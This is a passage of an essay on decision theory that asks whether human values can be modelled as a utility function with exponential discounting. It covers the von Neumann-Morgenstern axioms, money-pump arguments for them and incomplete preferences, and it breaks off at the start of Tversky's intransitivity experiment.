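# Can human values be modelled as a utility function with exponential discounting?

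## What does it mean to say that a person's values are a utility function with a discount rate?

In economics and decision theory, a utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes a person prefers. A discount rate measures how quickly an outcome's weight shrinks with its distance in the future. Combining the two gives a model of a person's values in which she ranks her options by adding up the utility at each date, with later utility counting for less. Discounting is exponential when the weight shrinks by the same proportion in every unit of time. Economists use this model to study saving, borrowing and other choices between now and later, and to weigh public projects in cost-benefit analysis.

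The idea of utility is much older than the discounting formula. It began as a correction to the first formal decision theory. The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, credits that theory to Blaise Pascal, who in the 1650s valued a gamble at its average payout in money. Daniel Bernoulli objected in 1738 that an extra coin means less to a rich man than to a poor one. He and Gabriel Cramer independently proposed averaging the utility of money instead of the money itself, and Bernoulli took the utility of a person's total wealth to be its logarithm. If a ticket has an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing, Bernoulli's formula implies that a man with 100,000 ducats should buy it for 9,000, while someone who owns the ticket and 100 ducats should sell it for anything above roughly 1,300.

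Bernoulli gave everyone the same utility function, but people differ, and few could report their own utilities by introspection. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern avoided this problem by deriving a person's utilities from their preferences.

### From preferences to numbers

A preference here is a person's ranking of one option as better than, or as good as, another. It need not be selfish, since she may prefer giving money away to spending it. The options are lotteries, which are sets of outcomes, each with a stated probability. A sure thing is a lottery in which one outcome has probability 1.

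Write L ≽ M when she likes L at least as well as M, L ≻ M when she strictly prefers L, and L ~ M when she is indifferent. Write pL + (1 − p)N for the lottery that yields L with probability p and N otherwise. The VNM axioms, after von Neumann and Morgenstern, are four conditions on her preferences:

- Completeness: for any L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L (or both). She can compare every pair.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
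- Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, some probability p strictly between 0 and 1 makes pL + (1 − p)N ~ M.
- Independence: L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N, for every N and every p above 0. Mixing the same third lottery into both options leaves her ranking alone.

Continuity is a stronger requirement than it looks. The essay *VNM expected utility theory* gives the example of someone who prefers green socks to red ones and would like immortality far more than either. Continuity requires her to give up some very small chance of immortality to get the green socks. If she refuses every such trade, however small the chance, she violates the axiom, but it is hard to see her as confused.

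Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function u such that she likes one lottery at least as well as another exactly when its expected utility, Σ pᵢu(xᵢ), is at least as high. Here xᵢ is each possible outcome and pᵢ is its probability. The function is unique except for its scale and zero point. If u represents her preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, much as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

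The proof also shows how to measure utility. Suppose a woman prefers a job in Lisbon (A) to her present job (B), and her present job to unemployment (C). We can set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0 because the scale and zero point are arbitrary. We then offer her a lottery between A and C, and raise the chance of A until she is indifferent between the lottery and B. If she is indifferent at a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, then u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

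Fitting one number to one answer doesn't test the model, so we also need her preferences about a part-time post (D). Suppose she is indifferent between D and a lottery with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of C. Then u(D) = 0.4, and the axioms imply that she is indifferent between her present post (B) and a fair coin flip between Lisbon (A) and D, a choice she has not yet been asked about. Independence lets us replace D with the lottery she ranks equal to it. The coin flip then gives a 50% chance of A plus half of a 40% chance, or 70% in total, and a 30% chance of C. She has already ranked that lottery equal to B. If she strictly prefers B to the coin flip, no utility function over these four outcomes fits her preferences.

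The gaps between the utilities matter as well as their order. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker who expects rain with probability 0.6 has to decide whether to take an umbrella. Suppose being dry without an umbrella has utility 10, being dry with one has 5, and being wet has 0. Taking the umbrella then has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2 instead, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4.

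The theorem does not support reading u(B) = 0.7 as "70% as much happiness as Lisbon". If someone refuses to stake $100 on a 10% chance of $1,000, it follows only that u($100) is greater than 0.1u($1,000) + 0.9u($0). She may have little use for the extra $900, or she may dislike risk, and her utilities would be the same in either case. Two people's utilities can't be compared either, because each person's scale and zero point are arbitrary.

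### Adding time

So far time has played no part. We could apply the theorem to outcomes that are whole lives, or whole sequences of events. A person who satisfies the axioms would then have a utility for each sequence, but that utility could depend on the sequence in any way. For example, she might care whether her life improves, or about having done a certain thing once.

The discounted utility model is a far narrower claim. Let x₀ be what happens now, x₁ what happens one period from now, and so on. The model gives the whole sequence the value

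U = D(0)u(x₀) + D(1)u(x₁) + D(2)u(x₂) + … = Σ D(t)u(xₜ).

Here u gives the utility of what happens within a single period. The discount function D(t) is the weight given now to utility that arrives after a delay t, with D(0) = 1. In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, the philosopher Craig Callender compares D to an exchange rate, with the future as the foreign country.

Exponential discounting reduces the weight D(t) by the same proportion each period, so D(t) = 1/(1 + ρ)ᵗ, where ρ is the discount rate per period. In continuous time, D(t) = exp(−rt), where r is the discount rate. If ρ is 25% a year, r is about 0.22, and the weights for this year, next year and the year after are 1, 0.8 and 0.64.

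Suppose someone can take a job now, with utilities of 10, 10 and 10 over three years, or study first, with utilities of 5, 5 and 22. Without discounting, studying has the higher total utility, 32 to 30. At a discount rate of 25% a year, the job is worth 10 + 8 + 6.4 = 24.4 and studying is worth 5 + 4 + 14.08 = 23.08, so she takes the job. At 10% a year she studies, because the totals are about 27.7 for studying and 27.4 for the job. Under exponential discounting, postponing both plans by a year multiplies both totals by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. Many economists favour exponential discounting for this property, though the formula alone doesn't justify it.

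The formula makes psychological assumptions that are easy to miss, and *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) sets them out one at a time. The largest is that utility is separable across periods. Because the total is a sum, a steady life and a turbulent one are equally good if their discounted totals are the same, so the model cannot represent a preference for one pattern over the other. What happens in one period also cannot change the value of what happens in another. This implies that a person's preference between Italian and Thai food tonight does not depend on whether she ate Italian last night, but for most people it plainly does. The economist Paul Samuelson, who introduced the exponential model, made the same point in 1952 about wine and milk.

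The model also applies the same discount rate to every kind of good. If someone discounts the enjoyment of holidays faster than the enjoyment of bananas, she has two rates, and as Frederick and colleagues remark, the notion of a single time preference then loses its meaning. In most applications, economists also assume that u stays the same from year to year, so her tastes never change. They also assume that she considers each offer alongside all her other plans. To decide whether to give up $5,000 today for $10,000 in five years, she should work out her best lifetime spending plan with and without the offer and compare the two, a calculation few people could do.

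The discount function D applies to utility, which often confuses people because most of them know discounting from money. Someone may prefer $100 today to $100 next year because she might die first, because she doubts that the money will come, or because she expects to be richer by then. None of these reasons shows that she cares less about later utility as such. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason for caring less about a future consequence, and "time preference" only for preferring earlier utility to later utility.

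Even when a person fits the model, her choices may not determine her discount rate. Suppose an experimenter observes only choices between single dated rewards, and finds that she is indifferent between $80 now and $100 in a year. With u(x) = x and a yearly discount factor of 0.8, both options are worth 80. With u(x) = x² and a factor of 0.64, both are worth 6,400. Squaring every discounted value preserves the ranking, so the two descriptions predict the same choices between single rewards despite their different discount rates. Their predictions differ only for sequences of rewards. If she could have either $90 now or $50 now and another $50 in a year, she would be indifferent under the first description but take the $90 under the second. The economists Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1982 that, in general, many pairs of a discount rate and a utility function represent the same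 preferences over dated rewards.

Taking u from a person's choices between lotteries and using it in the discounted sum assumes that the same utility function applies to both risk and time. The spacing of utilities in the VNM theorem comes from her attitude to gambles, while the spacing in the discounted sum comes from her trade-offs between periods. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) notes that the two have a different status. A woman who is timid about gambles might be quite content to have her income arrive unevenly, and the assumption rules this out.

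### Samuelson's disclaimer

Samuelson published the exponential model in 1937, in an article on the measurement of utility. Fievet argues that he wanted to measure utility on a scale more informative than a ranking, and had little interest in founding a theory of choice over time. In his procedure, a person receives a sum of money to spend over a fixed period, and any unspent money earns interest at rate i. If she maximises discounted utility, the extra utility from spending slightly more at time t must be proportional to exp((r − i)t), where r is her discount rate. When i equals r, the exponent is zero and she spends evenly. An experimenter can therefore find r by varying i until she spends evenly, and can recover the shape of her utility function u from how she spends at other interest rates.

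The procedure depends on the person maximising a sum of this form, an assumption Samuelson called "completely arbitrary". He made the discount rate constant "for simplicity". He did not present the model as a guide to what people ought to do, and wrote that "any connection between utility as discussed here and any welfare concept is disavowed". Callender adds that Samuelson thought modern economists should be impatient with the idea that such an exercise could guide ethical judgments of policy.

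His colleagues paid little attention. Frederick and colleagues report that the model was adopted almost instantly by economists, both as a description of how people behave and as a standard for public policy. They attribute its success to its simplicity and its resemblance to the compound interest formula, and point out that nobody had shown by experiment that it was true.

### Three different claims

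Somebody who asserts that a person's values are a utility function with a discount rate could mean any of three things:

- The model predicts her choices.
- The model describes what she values.
- The model describes what she would value if she were rational.

People often confuse these claims, but evidence that bears on one may be irrelevant to another. The sensible way to test whether the model predicts a person's choices is to compare it with its rivals in experiments. It could pass even if nothing in her head resembled a utility function. Whether the model describes what she values is harder to establish, because people sometimes choose against their own values. A smoker who longs to quit buys cigarettes, and a model that predicts the purchase may still be wrong about what matters to her. Whether the model describes what she would value if she were rational depends on arguments about the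 axioms and the discount schedule, including the argument that others could exploit anyone who violates them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that bad predictions do not refute this last claim, because people may choose badly.

Buchak similarly distinguishes three uses of decision theory. Psychologists use it descriptively, to model behaviour. Philosophers use it normatively, to say how people ought to choose, and interpretively, to work out what people believe and desire from what they do. She also describes a dispute about what utility is. On the view she calls formalism, a utility function is only a convenient summary of a person's preferences, while on what she calls psychological realism, it refers to something in the person, such as the strength of their desires.

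Formalists and realists interpret "her values are a utility function" differently. For a formalist, it means only that her preferences obey certain axioms. A realist means more, and the VNM theorem cannot establish that further claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from several philosophers that being representable by a utility function is not the same as having one. If her preferences fit the usual account, on which she has coherent probabilities and maximises expected utility, they also fit another account, on which her degrees of belief break the laws of probability and she maximises something else, so her preferences alone do not show which account is true of her.

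The claim about rationality is also easy to misread. Buchak distinguishes two readings of "maximise expected utility": "given your utility function, maximise its expectation" and "be such that there is some utility function whose expectation you maximise". Only the second is equivalent to obeying the axioms. Suppose a woman prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No utility function fits her preferences, so she doesn't yet have one to maximise. She could become consistent by reversing any one of the three preferences, and which one she reversed would determine whether A, B or C came out on top. All three changes satisfy the axioms equally well, so saying what she would value if rational requires a further account of which preferences she should keep.

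### Why some utility function always fits

Each of the three claims can also be made trivially true. If we score the action a person took as 1 and every alternative as 0, she has maximised utility whatever she did, even if she spends all day flipping coins. This also works for the woman with cyclic preferences if we describe her outcomes finely enough. "B when the alternative was C" then counts as a different outcome from "B when the alternative was A", so her preferences no longer form a cycle.

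The problem is that no outcome appears twice. In the example of the posts, we could learn something about the coin toss between A and D from her answers about B and D because the same outcomes appeared in different questions. If "the part-time post, as offered in the third question" is a separate outcome, her earlier answers give us no information about it. So the claim that she has a utility function has content only if somebody fixes a restricted set of outcomes before looking at what she chose.

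Some fine distinctions between outcomes are legitimate. *VNM expected utility theory* discusses a parent who is indifferent between giving a car to her son and giving it to her daughter, but who would rather toss a coin than pick one. This violates independence, which implies that a mixture of two equally good options is exactly as good as either. An obvious remedy is to count "the car goes to my son after a fair toss" as a different and better outcome than "the car goes to my son". This seems right, since she cares partly about fairness. But the remedy conflicts with the theorem's assumption that the source of the chances does not matter to her. The theorem also requires her to rank every lottery over her outcomes, including one that yields "the car goes to my son after a fair toss" with certainty and without any toss, and it is unclear what that lottery would be.

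So the set of outcomes should include the differences she cares about and no others, but choosing that set requires knowing a good deal about her values beforehand.

The same manoeuvre works on discounting. If u can change from period to period, we can double the utility of everything that happens next year, halve D(1), and leave every total unchanged. Any discount schedule can then be rewritten as an exponential one by moving the difference into u. The model rules this out by keeping u fixed. In Callender's example, cake is the same good today as tomorrow, and only D depends on the date. A constant discount rate is a substantive claim about a person only if we hold her utility for cake fixed over time.

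A discussion on an internet forum shows how easily people confuse these claims. The writer who started it objected to talking about individual people's utility functions. The writer accepted that one could in principle construct an enormously complicated function for anybody, but questioned whether it would be useful, and described an alternative called decision field theory, a model by the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend. Suppose one option yields 200 in one state of the world and −200 in another, while a second option yields −500 and 500 in the same two states. If the first state has probability 0.6, the expected utilities are 40 and −100, and someone who maximises expected utility always takes the first option. In decision field theory, the person's attention shifts between the two states while she deliberates. Each moment of attention adds weight to one option or the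 other, and she acts when the balance reaches a threshold, so she sometimes takes the option with the lower expected utility.

All of that is about predicting choices, yet the writer concluded with a general warning against applying utility functions to people. One reader replied that microeconomics predicts behaviour rather well with a simple model of rationality. Another found decision field theory itself encouraging, because it seemed to separate what people want from the effects of attention and noise. On that reading, the failed predictions don't count against the claim about values. A third offered the 1-and-0 construction and concluded that nothing was wrong with utility-based models, although the construction can't be used to predict choices and isn't a description of anyone's values.

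Somebody asked whether the subject was human behaviour or human values. One reader wondered why, if people lack utility functions, nobody on the forum had grown rich by selling them combinations of bets that were sure to lose. The same reader suggested that most people suspect a trick and turn down clever-looking bets.

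## Does the threat of exploitation show that preferences must fit a utility function?

The forum reader who asked why nobody had grown rich from people without utility functions was relying on an old argument. If a person's preferences violate the VNM axioms, a trader can offer her a series of deals that she is willing to accept one by one but that together leave her with less than she started with. Such preferences seem irrational, so a rational person's preferences must satisfy the axioms and, by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, fit a utility function.

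This argument has two versions, which people often confuse. A Dutch book is a set of bets that exploits someone's degrees of belief, while a money pump is a series of trades that exploits her preferences.

### Dutch books

Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% confident that it won't. A bookmaker sells one ticket that pays $1 if it rains and another that pays $1 if it doesn't. For sums this small, we can assume she will pay $0.60 for each, so she buys both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she loses $0.20 whatever the weather. If she were only 40% confident of each, the bookmaker could buy both tickets from her at $0.40 each. She would collect $0.80 and owe $1, again losing $0.20. She avoids a guaranteed loss only if her two degrees of belief add up to 100%.

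The argument goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. In general, a bookmaker can find bets of this kind exactly when someone's degrees of belief break the laws of probability. The argument therefore only constrains degrees of belief. If a person is 60% confident of rain and 40% confident of no rain, those beliefs obey the laws of probability, even if she also prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples. The VNM axioms are conditions on preferences, so we need money pumps to defend them.

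### A pump against cyclic preferences

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Gustafsson (2022) tries to defend all four axioms in this way. By his standard, a money pump counts against someone's preferences only if she pays for something she could have kept for free, despite knowing every offer in advance. If the trader knows something she doesn't, we can blame her loss on ignorance.

His opening example dates from 1955 and concerns an academic with three possible contracts:

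- A: a full professorship at $5,000.
- B: an associate professorship at $5,500.
- C: an assistant professorship at $6,000.

She prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the extra prestige costs her only a little salary. But she prefers C to A, because C pays much more, so her preferences form a cycle.

She starts with A. The dean offers her C in exchange, and she accepts. He then offers B for C, and she accepts. Then he offers A in exchange for B and a $20 fee. Since she prefers A to B, she should be willing to pay some fee to switch, and we can suppose that she would pay $20. She now has A less $20 (call this A−), when she could have kept A by ignoring him. The dean can then repeat the same offers.

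This is the standard money pump, and it works only on someone who never looks ahead. If she knows what the dean is planning, she can use backward induction, which means predicting what she would do at the last offer and using that to decide what to do at the one before. At the last offer she would be holding B and would pay for A−. Accepting B at the second offer therefore leads to A−, while refusing means keeping C. She prefers C to A, and so presumably to A−, so she refuses. The first offer is then a choice between C and A, so she takes C, the assistant professorship, and pays nothing.

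### The Upfront Money Pump

Gustafsson and the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz developed a different series of offers. The academic again starts with A, and the dean tells her exactly what he will do. First he will offer to go away if she pays him $20. If she refuses, he will offer her B for A. If she refuses that too, he will offer her C for A. The dealings end as soon as she accepts an offer.

We can work backwards again:

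- At the third offer she chooses between C and A. She prefers C, so she would accept.
- At the second offer she can have B, or refuse and end up with C. She prefers B, so she would accept.
- At the first offer she can have A−, or refuse and end up with B. She prefers A− to B, so she pays the $20.

She has now paid for A, although she could have kept it for free by refusing all three offers. She pays because she correctly predicts that she would not hold on to A, so foresight doesn't protect her. The same construction works for a cycle of any length. If small sums don't disturb her preferences, the dean can add earlier and larger demands until she pays over $1,000,000 to keep what she already had.

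Critics of backward induction object that it usually requires a person to assume she will choose rationally even at points she could reach only by choosing irrationally, and it is not obvious why she should trust herself after such a mistake. Gustafsson shows that the Upfront Money Pump doesn't need this assumption. Suppose she could reach the third offer without making an irrational choice. At the second offer, she would then know that refusing B leads to C, so refusing B would be irrational, which contradicts the supposition. Now suppose she could reach the second offer without making an irrational choice. She would accept B there, so refusing A− at the first offer would mean choosing B over something she prefers, which is also irrational. Rationality therefore requires her to pay at the first offer.

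Most people will never meet this dean, but Gustafsson thinks this is irrelevant, because a person's rationality shouldn't depend on whom she happens to meet. He doesn't claim that cyclic preferences are likely to cost her money. He assumes that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force someone into irrationality in even one possible situation. Without this assumption, someone with cyclic preferences could agree that she would lose to the dean and still see no reason to change them.

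### Can she just stick to a plan?

An obvious response is that she should decide at the outset to refuse all three offers and then refuse them, which would leave her with A and her $20. The philosopher Edward McClennen set out this approach, called resolute choice, in the 1980s. A resolute person acts on the plan she has adopted, even when she would have chosen differently without it.

Gustafsson replies that this stops being plausible when we consider the third offer, where she can have C instead of A. If she refuses C while still preferring it, all things considered, she is choosing against her own preference, which he regards as irrational. If making the plan has changed her preferences so that she now prefers A to C, she has escaped by giving up her cyclic preferences, which is what the argument was supposed to show she should do. If making the plan leaves her unable to accept C, like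 Odysseus tied to the mast, then she had an extra option that the dean's series didn't contain, and we can suppose that using it would not be worthwhile.

A better way to be resolute is to care about keeping one's plans. If she does, the third offer is a choice between "A, having kept my plan" and "C, having broken it", not just between A and C. She can prefer to keep her plan and get A without contradicting her other preferences. Or she may hate being money-pumped, and think worse of A− when she could have had A.

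Describing outcomes finely enough can remove any inconsistency in preferences, so Gustafsson limits how finely they may be described. His rule is that we should treat two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them. This rule permits some redescription. Suppose a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home because refusing to go would be cowardly. He may reasonably mind being a coward, so staying at home as a coward is a different outcome from merely staying at home, and his preferences need not form a cycle. Gustafsson also allows a concern for fairness, such as the concern of the parent who tossed a coin for the car. But he denies that anybody may rationally care, for its own sake, about having kept a plan or about not being pumped, because the reasons for adopting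 the plan have lapsed by the third offer and lost opportunities are sunk costs.

Gustafsson may be right. But his argument now depends on a view about what is worth caring about, as well as on the threat of exploitation, and he acknowledges that he has departed from a purely formal decision theory. It is also hard to see why fairness should count as worth caring about and constancy shouldn't. A woman who values doing what she has resolved to do, and would give up some salary for it, isn't obviously confused. The Upfront Money Pump works against someone whose preferences still form a cycle once we have described her outcomes by everything she may reasonably care about, and such a cycle is much harder to defend.

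### Must she be able to compare everything?

Someone can avoid cycles and still violate the axioms, because she may be unable to rank some of her options. The completeness axiom rules this out, and Gustafsson assumes it when he argues for transitivity, independence and continuity. He also assumes transitivity when he argues for independence, and both transitivity and independence when he argues for continuity.

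Suppose a woman cannot decide between a job as a lawyer (A) and a place in an orchestra (B), and neither seems better to her. Now suppose the lawyer's job paid $500 more, and call this option A+. She certainly prefers A+ to A, so if she were indifferent between A and B, she would prefer A+ to B. But she is still just as torn between A+ and B. She therefore has what Gustafsson calls a preferential gap between B and each of the lawyer's jobs.

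No utility function fits these preferences. If options between which she has no preference must have equal utility, then u(A) = u(B) = u(A+), but she prefers A+ to A. *Why Not Subagents?* makes the same point about someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them.

Suppose she holds A+, and a trader offers to swap it for B and then to swap B for A. She doesn't prefer what she holds to what he offers in either swap, so she might accept both and end up with A when she could have had A+. But nothing compels her to accept both offers. She might just as well stop at B, and then the trader has only exchanged one post for another. Gustafsson agrees that this simple pump is not a plausible way to exploit anyone.

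Gustafsson therefore argues for a principle of precaution. Suppose she can either keep A+ or move on to a choice between A and B. If she moved on and took A, she would give up $500 for nothing, so her two choices together would be irrational. Gustafsson infers that at least one of them must be irrational by itself. Taking A over B can't be irrational, because A+ is no longer available by then and she has no preference between A and B. So moving on must be irrational. And since the rationality of a choice can't depend on what she does afterwards, moving on is irrational even if she would go on to choose B.

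With this principle he can construct a pump that does compel her to pay. She starts with A+, the law post with an extra $500, and the trader makes up to four offers:

1. He will go away for $100, leaving her with an extra $400.
2. If she refuses, he will go away for $200, leaving her with an extra $300.
3. If she refuses again, he will give her B for A+.
4. If she refuses that as well, he will give her B less $100 for A+.

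She can't rank the options at the fourth offer, so she might accept or refuse it. Precaution therefore requires her to take B at the third offer, because if she refuses, she might end up with B less $100 and can't get anything she prefers to B. At the second offer she is in effect choosing between B and the law post with an extra $300, and again she might choose either. So precaution requires her to pay $100 at the first offer, because if she refuses, she might end up with only $300 extra and can't get anything she prefers to the post with $400 extra. She pays, although she could have kept the full $500 by refusing every offer.

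### Thornley's way out

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that someone with incomplete preferences can avoid all of this by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. If she gives up A+ for B, she will not then swap B for A. This policy also protects her from the four offers. After refusing the law post with $400 extra, she will not accept it with $300 extra, and after refusing B she will not accept B less $100. She can therefore refuse the first offer knowing that she will end up with A+ or B, neither of which she likes less than paying.

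The policy is attractive because it never requires her to act against a preference. Thornley's proof assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows which offers are coming, and that she can reason backwards. Suppose she gave up X to choose between Y and Z, and the policy forbids Y because she likes it less than X. Taking Z would go against her preferences only if she liked Z even less than Y. But then, by transitivity, she would like both Y and Z less than X, and with foresight she would never have given up X to choose between them.

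Gustafsson had already considered a closely related rule: a person follows her plan as long as she doesn't prefer to abandon it. He accepts that the rule would block his argument for completeness if rationality required people to follow it. But he cannot see what would be irrational about abandoning a plan she has no preference for keeping. At the fourth offer, it no longer matters that she could once have had B.

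Even if Gustafsson is right, Thornley only needs the policy to be permissible. A woman who is certain that she will follow it is certain that she won't throw money away. On Gustafsson's view, she must still pay $100 to guard against a choice she knows she will never make. He notes that this is puzzling, and correctly points out that his argument assumes nothing about what she expects to do. But that seems a better reason to doubt the argument than to pay the $100.

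Thornley also argued more broadly that no theorem shows that agents who don't maximise expected utility are liable to end up with dominated outcomes, though many writers had claimed that such theorems exist. A dominated outcome is one that the agent herself considers worse than another she could have had. The VNM theorem is not about losses, and the Dutch book results concern only beliefs. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

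One critic responded by proving a small theorem. If a person can always name the price she would pay to move from one situation to another, and no round trip ever loses her money overall, then her preferences contain no three-step cycle. Thornley agreed that this was a theorem, but it doesn't show that the person maximises expected utility. It also assumes completeness, as the critic acknowledged, since she has a price for every move.

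### Would she be better off filling the gaps?

A more ambitious reply to Thornley is that people with incomplete preferences have a reason to complete them. *Why Not Subagents?* treats such a person as a kind of committee whose members each have a complete ranking. In our example, one member ranks the orchestra above both law posts and another ranks it below both. Suppose the committee accepts a swap only if nobody objects. If the woman holds A and can reach A+ only through B, the member who favours the law will veto B, and she will be stuck with A when she could have had A+. The paper concludes that the members would do better to sign a binding contract, which could leave some choices to chance, and that this would in effect complete the committee's preferences.

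In a reply to *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley attributed this result to the veto rule. The rule applies to one swap at a time, so it misses gains that take two swaps to reach. A woman who looks ahead can accept B on the way to A+ without first deciding how the law compares with music.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops this line of thought formally, distinguishing a person whose preferences never compel her to accept a sure loss from one who, in addition, never passes up a sure gain. It proposes a rule for choosing among whole plans, and derives conditions under which someone who follows it never takes a course that foreseeably leaves her worse off. Never passing up a sure gain is a demanding requirement in general. Gustafsson describes a trader who offers her more and more money in an endless series, but takes it all back and charges a fee if she never stops accepting. There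 is nothing wrong with preferring more money to less, yet wherever she stops, she could have had more by stopping later.

A critic of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that someone following the rule still completes their preferences, just earlier, at the first step. The objection is partly right. After giving up A+ for B, a woman who follows Thornley's policy will refuse to swap B for A, as if she preferred B to A. The more options she has turned down, the more she behaves like someone with a complete ranking. But the apparent ranking depends on her history. If she had started with B plus $500 and given it up for A, she would refuse to swap A for B. An observer would then infer the opposite ranking, although her values are the same in both cases.

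A commenter on *Let's look for coherence theorems* raised a different worry, about a woman who turns down her first suitor, finds every later one worse, refuses them all because of the policy, and ends up alone. If she would have preferred any of those marriages to being alone, the policy has left her worse off. But Thornley's proof doesn't cover her case, because it applies only to someone who knows who is coming, and she didn't. If instead she can't compare being alone with any of the marriages, her outcome isn't dominated. That is limited reassurance, because the fewer comparisons a person makes, the easier it is for her to avoid dominated outcomes.

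### Transitivity and independence

Suppose for now that rationality requires completeness. Ruling out cycles of strict preference still doesn't guarantee transitivity, because indifference can also be intransitive. Gustafsson gives the example of someone who can't taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two lumps and three, but can tell one lump from three and prefers three. If she cares only about taste, she is indifferent between one and two and between two and three, but not between one and three, so no utility function can represent her preferences.

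To exploit her, Gustafsson uses gambles. Suppose the roll of a die determines how many lumps she gets:

| Gamble | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |
| H | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| K | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |

If the die shows 1 or 2, she prefers what G gives her to what H gives her, and otherwise she is indifferent, so she should prefer G to H. By the same reasoning, she should prefer H to K and K to G. This is a cycle of strict preferences, so the Upfront Money Pump applies. She could reply that she is indifferent between the three gambles because each gives the same one-in-three chance of each cup. But then she has to deny that one gamble is better than another when it never gives her a worse cup and sometimes gives her a better one.

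The pump for independence uses chance differently. Suppose a woman prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. But she prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because now she might get nothing either way. These preferences violate independence, because each option in the second pair is just a two-in-three chance of getting the corresponding option in the first.

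Suppose she has a ticket for the draw, and the prize is the even chance of $3 million. A trader offers to go away for $100. If she refuses and wins the draw, he will offer to replace her prize with $1 million for certain, and she knows she would accept. Refusing to pay therefore gives her a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which she likes less than her ticket. If $100 is small enough, she pays, even though she could have kept the ticket for free by refusing both offers.

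She might again try to be resolute by deciding before the draw to keep the gamble. Gustafsson replies, as before, that once she has won, she prefers the certain million and has no reason to honour a plan that no longer serves her preferences.

This pump works against someone whose preference reverses, but the VNM theorem also requires that her preference for one prize over another not become indifference when each is offered through the same draw. Gustafsson shows that such indifference leads to a reversal. The trader can reduce the prize she prefers by so little that she still prefers it to the other. She ranks a draw for the reduced prize below a draw for the full one. Because she is indifferent between a draw for the full prize and a draw for the other prize, she also ranks the draw for the reduced prize below the draw for the other. Her preference between the reduced prize and the other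 therefore reverses when each is offered through the draw, and the trader can exploit her as before. This derivation depends on transitivity, which Gustafsson has defended only for people with complete preferences.

Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, holds that rationality doesn't require complete preferences, and therefore doesn't require transitive ones either. Preferences need only be Suzumura consistent. If a person likes X₁ at least as well as X₂, X₂ at least as well as X₃, and so on down to Xₙ, then she must not strictly prefer Xₙ to X₁, but she may have no view about how the two compare. Gustafsson has money pumps for this weaker condition, and for the ban on reversals, that do not assume completeness. Someone who accepts those pumps and Thornley's policy should conclude that rational preferences contain no cycles of this kind, but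 she has no reason yet to conclude that they fit a utility function.

### Continuity

Gustafsson concedes that he has no true money pump for continuity. Suppose someone prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would not accept any chance of death, however small, for the second bar. If she holds a lottery that almost certainly yields two bars and otherwise kills her, she will pay a fixed fee to remove the risk. She will pay the same fee whether the risk is one in a billion or one in a trillion, so a trader can collect it for removing almost no risk.

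But she does get something for her money. To call her irrational, Gustafsson needs a further principle that rules out trades arbitrarily close to pure exploitation, which he concedes may be less plausible than the principle that rules out exploitation itself. He also points out that a person could rank lotteries by their chances of the worst outcome and consider better outcomes only to break ties. Such a person's preferences would satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, and nobody could exploit her for a sure loss. Gustafsson finds the argument for continuity compelling if no one may rationally prefer one thing infinitely more than another, but it has little force for someone who thinks that death is infinitely worse than missing a candy bar.

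*Let's look for coherence theorems* describes a game in which a cautious player avoids domination without maximising expected utility. The player can refuse to play and get 0, or name a whole number. She gets −1 if it matches a hidden number and +1 otherwise. The payoffs only rank the outcomes. Refusing is not dominated, because any number she names might be the hidden one. Yet no expected-utility maximiser would refuse. Suppose winning is worth w more than refusing, losing is worth l less, and her probability that the hidden number is k is pₖ. Then naming k is better than refusing whenever pₖ is below w/(w + l). Some of the probabilities must be below this threshold, because there are infinitely many of them and they add up to at most 1.

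One commenter objected that such a player passes up free money, and that her play should count as dominated under a good account of domination. The essay's writer replied that the idea of good odds is part of what the theorem was meant to establish. The game also has infinitely many possible moves, and the writer left open whether a similar example exists among games of bounded length.

### A requirement, not a description

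If all of Gustafsson's arguments succeeded, including the approximate one for continuity, they would show that rationality requires a person's preferences to fit a utility function, but not that anybody's preferences actually do. We couldn't find out whether they do by looking for people whom traders have ruined. Someone with cyclic preferences may stop dealing with the dean after losing her first $20, or change her mind about the contracts, in which case Gustafsson thinks she has learned the lesson of the argument. She would still have had cyclic preferences, even though she lost little money.

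## Are people's preferences transitive?

A more direct way to look for cyclic preferences is to offer someone the same few options in pairs, many times over, and see whether her choices go round in a circle. The best-known experiment of this kind is by the psychologist Amos Tversky. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, gave Harvard undergraduates pairs of the following gambles, each of which paid either its prize or nothing:

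| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
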